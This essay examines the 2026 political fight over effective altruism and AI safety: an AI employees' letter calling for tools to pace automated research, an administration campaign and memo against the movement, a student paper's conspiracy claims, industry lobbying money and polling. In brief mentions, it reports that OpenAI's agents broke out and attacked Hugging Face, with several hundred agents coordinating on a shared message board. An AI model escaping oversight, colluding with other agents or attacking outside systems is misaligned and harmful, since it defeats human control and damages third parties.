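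Some people in the movement were meanwhile looking for allies on the right. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* described their role in the origins of Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Other Trump allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", meaning a donors' campaign disguised as a grassroots one. It may have been partly that, and its backers should have been open about their role. But the signatories could still have meant what they signed, and Bannon had already endorsed a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

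### What the July letter asked for

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

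The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes tools for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who strongly supported the request, considered the letter skillful partly because someone could sign it without believing that the moment to intervene had come or taking a position on extinction.

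The signatories disagreed about much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing them before the government stepped in.

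Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, and Anthropic and OpenAI responded favourably, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

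### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration's public campaign began in mid-September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a Pentagon account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" early that week.

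The slogan appeared over a picture of Trump saluting, and Singer at first took it for satire. The account is named "Department of War CTO", and Mother Jones (2026) had identified it in June as belonging to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. On 15 September he told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and the account posted the clip. Much of the most quoted material therefore came from one office. The administration as a whole also cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, so the office was not acting against its wishes.

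On 24 September Axios reported that a memo attacking the movement was circulating in the White House. Its author, whom Axios didn't name, was one of Trump's political advisers but didn't work for the White House. Some later accounts left out that detail. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, called the document "a White House memo". White House staff evidently read it, but its circulation doesn't show that the White House adopted it as policy.

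Singer says the memo's title describes it as opposition research, and the extracts Curi and Caputo published fit that description. The memo accuses the movement of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It also raises abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Amodei. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it lists his family and professional connections to the movement. Those connections are real, and some effective altruists are concerned about shrimp. In the hostile account *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican cites research by the think tank Rethink Priorities that gave 32 shrimps the same "moral weight" as one person, but concedes that the researchers were careful not to present this as an absolute exchange rate. None of this is relevant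 to whether companies can control their AI systems.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made a more serious criticism by comparing AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). In his view, both claim special knowledge of where history is going, with AI safety advocates treating its course as probable rather than inevitable, and both conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good. This resembles AlgorithmWatch's objection that nobody can check the probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Sankar's criticism applies to some strong longtermists, but less well to people who ask legislators to write rules, since voters can remove legislators.

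The administration's main policy argument was that a slowdown would let China win. That argument deserves an answer regardless of who funded the other side's research. The letter's signatories had tried to answer it by calling for an international effort, but they didn't explain how to persuade China to join or how to check that it complied.

People sometimes confuse the attack on effective altruism with another inquiry from the same weeks. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reported that on 22 September two Republican House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate China-linked charities that they suspected of financing opposition to American data centres. Their letter concerned a network around Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai, not the donors who pay for AI safety research.

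### Did anyone plan it?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case for a conspiracy. It claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It says they used, in turn, the attack on Hugging Face, the July letter, METR and Redwood Research's report on the attack, and Coxon's resignation. Most of its evidence consists of jobs, grants, donations, Effective Altruism Forum accounts and, in a few cases, former romantic partners.

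Several of its claims are wrong or misleading. Even Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, which attacks the Future of Life Institute for offering religious groups grants of up to $300,000, corrects one of them by naming Max Tegmark as the institute's president.

| The Review's claim | What other records show |
|---|---|
| 1,300 employees signed the letter on 28 July. | The copy that akrolsmir saved that day has 1,134 names or anonymous entries. |
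| The letter called on the government to slow AI development. | Its signatories asked for tools that would make pacing possible. |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute. | He is one of several co-founders, and Tegmark is president. |
| More than 1,200 agents colluded in the break-out and attack. | METR's August report counts about 1,200 agents on a shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. |
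| Two congressmen who introduced AI bills took donations from Anthropic. | Companies can't legally donate to federal candidates. Lists like the one it uses credit a company with gifts from its employees and its political committee. |

Some of the personal links are weak even if every fact is right. The Review notes that Page Hedley of Guidelight worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. By the Review's own dates, he worked there from 2024 to 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. The Review also applies the label "fellow effective altruist" to Jason Crawford, whose institute once employed another Guidelight leader. Crawford leads a separate movement for faster technological progress, and in 2021 he asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what divided the two movements. The Review treats Ted Lieu's bill, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure,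 as part of the pattern, but Lieu had signed the 22-word statement on extinction three years earlier.

The shared funding is real, but on its own it reveals little about planning. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the AI safety money on Manifund's list for 2025, so two organisations in the field will often have it in common. To take an invented figure, if seven in ten organisations had a grant from the same funder, about half of all pairs would share that funder by chance:

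0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The method can also be applied to the Review itself. Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel helped start the newspaper, and David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale worked on it as students. Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, now backs the AI industry's largest political committee. These connections do not show that the three planned the article.

The Review's best evidence concerns Coxon. It reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of Encode AI's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo. Coxon must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand, and the quick reposts suggest that some sympathisers knew about the announcement in advance. That would be coordinated publicity, which is normal for an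 announcement. It doesn't show that anyone asked him to resign, or that his resignation was part of a plan dating from July.

Two non-profits helped organise the July letter and said so openly. The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, and collecting more than 1,100 signatures in a week would have been hard without earlier preparation. If the organisers started before OpenAI's disclosure, the letter looks less like an attempt to exploit the attack. Real evidence of a joint plan would include messages in which the organisers, METR and Coxon agreed on a sequence of events, or a grant that required such a plan, but the Review produces neither.

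Shared funding is still a reason for caution. The Review points out that METR and Redwood's report came from people with long histories in the movement. Their independence from OpenAI doesn't rule out a prior belief that such incidents are extremely important. A second team with different funders could check the findings, and until one does, readers should know where the money came from.

### The industry's own money

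AI companies and investors were also spending heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation, said it had received $140 million in contributions and commitments and had $51 million available as of April 2026, according to WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. Its supporters include Lonsdale, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The $140 million includes pledges, so it doesn't show how much the committee has spent.

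On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Each side spent more than this, but the two sums make it hard to describe the contest as rich effective altruists against everyone else. The companies are also divided internally. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against regulation while its chief scientist signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI.

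Some of the industry's persuasion was covert. WIRED found that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, was paying social media influencers to promote AI and to warn about China. AI Directory's summary cites a lifestyle influencer who posted an Instagram video filmed in front of an American flag. Payments like these are better evidence of coordination than a shared former employer, because the payer decides what the money is for.

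The evidence is weaker in two other cases. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the same committee to fake accounts that mocked its opponents. Part of their case is timing. An account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding documents, and began posting about AI in October, around the time the non-profit began campaigning publicly. A supposed AI sceptic, "Jonathan Doomer", started posting about AI on the same day and went on to argue with the first account. The timing is suspicious, but the argument resembles the Review's argument about Coxon, and readers who found that one too thin shouldn't accept this one on timing alone. Johnston also has a stake in the subject, since he runs a watchdog group that criticises AI companies.

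Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* examines posts opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on the export of AI chips. Two influencers blamed "Democrats and their deep state partners", and several warned that the bill would give the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries a veto over Trump's China policy. The similar wording suggests a shared script, but it doesn't establish whether the influencers were paid, which is the question in the article's headline. Spending on such campaigns also doesn't show, by itself, that a legislator changed a vote.

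More money is coming to the movement's side. Pirate Wires expects people who became rich through AI to give in unusual ways, often through a small group of funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. If they do, critics will have more reason to worry about concentrated influence, whether or not the recipients of the money coordinate.

### What the public thinks

Americans probably became much more worried after the campaign for AI safety intensified in July, as we would expect if the campaign had manufactured public concern. But a majority already favoured a slowdown in March. The main results follow, with the questions worded as journalists and pollsters reported them.

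| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, March 2026 | Does AI development need to slow down? | 66% agreed |
| Politico, reported 23 September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
| David Shor, September | How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% said very or somewhat likely |
| David Shor, September | How likely is it that AI will cause widespread job loss in the next 5–10 years? | 80% said very or somewhat likely |

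Singer cites the Ipsos poll and Forlini the Politico one. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports the results of Shor, a Democratic pollster. Small differences in wording matter, because someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could reasonably call it "somewhat likely" that AI *could* pose a threat. The results therefore don't mean that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

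People can also hold an opinion without acting on it. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Forlini observes that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began attacking "doomers". The attacks may have drawn attention to the subject, but Coxon's post and Amodei's essay were reaching a huge audience at the same time.

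In the November midterm elections, Tomorrow Together, a political committee that backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. That was a better result than Flynn's in 2022, but committees can choose races they expect to win, and it was a good election for Democrats. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more of them named the cost of living, corruption, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement.

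Voters in ten states also decided local questions about data centres. In 44 of the 45 places with complete counts, they backed new restrictions or rejected new developments. The Center, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, admits that these votes are weak evidence of voters' views on loss of control, because the local campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and the environment.

### The movement answers

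Singer's main reply is that the administration has misunderstood the purpose of effective altruism. He points first to its work against global poverty. GiveWell estimates that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to its recommended charities, and that this will save over 340,000 lives. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement, 61% would have spent its resources on the present suffering of people and animals, and 35% on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He accepts that concern about AI has since grown a lot, so the survey is a poor guide to the movement's priorities in 2026.

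Singer is an awkward target for a campaign against doomers, because he has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. He now thinks that AI could cause extremely serious harm well short of extinction, and that the danger is no longer distant. He compares Trump's treatment of AI safety to his treatment of climate change, and fears that making AI safety a partisan issue will prevent the international cooperation it needs. His account of when the attack began is less reliable, because he traces the administration's hostility to the events of July and September 2026, although Sacks had made his charge in November 2025.

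Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and that he wanted to respond to the attention by explaining more. He also said that effective altruism is not the same as AI safety, because global health had received much more of the money for many years. That is a fair account of the past, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving plans to put far more money into AI safety than into GiveWell's recommendations.

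Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, though it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader suggests that no single organisation gives the movement orders. It is still unclear how much power the largest donors have, since they can shape a movement without leading it by deciding which of its projects survive.

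### The same suspicion, opposite remedies

Critics on the left had been making a similar complaint for years. In late 2024, New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*, which opened with Elon Musk jumping around at a Trump rally, argued that longtermism and related ideas were entering the political system. Two years later, Trump's officials presented the same movement as the enemy of their programme. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, October 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

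Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, refused to take either side in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It objected to military uses of AI but also warned against glorifying Anthropic, citing the company's links to effective altruism, which it described in Timnit Gebru's words as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". The memo in the White House also portrays the movement as cultish.

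Both groups of critics object to rich donors, unfamiliar moral ideas and influence that nobody voted for. But Gebru and her co-authors want stricter laws for AI companies, whereas Sacks has argued against regulating the industry. If the fellows with movement-funded salaries left Congress, Sacks would have fewer opponents there, but the AI ethics researchers would still want someone to speak for the people whom AI systems harm.

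They could in principle agree on disclosure. A law could require any group lobbying on AI to name its main donors, and require influencers to reveal who had paid for a post. It would apply equally to Encode AI, Humans First and Build American AI, and leave them all free to argue their positions.
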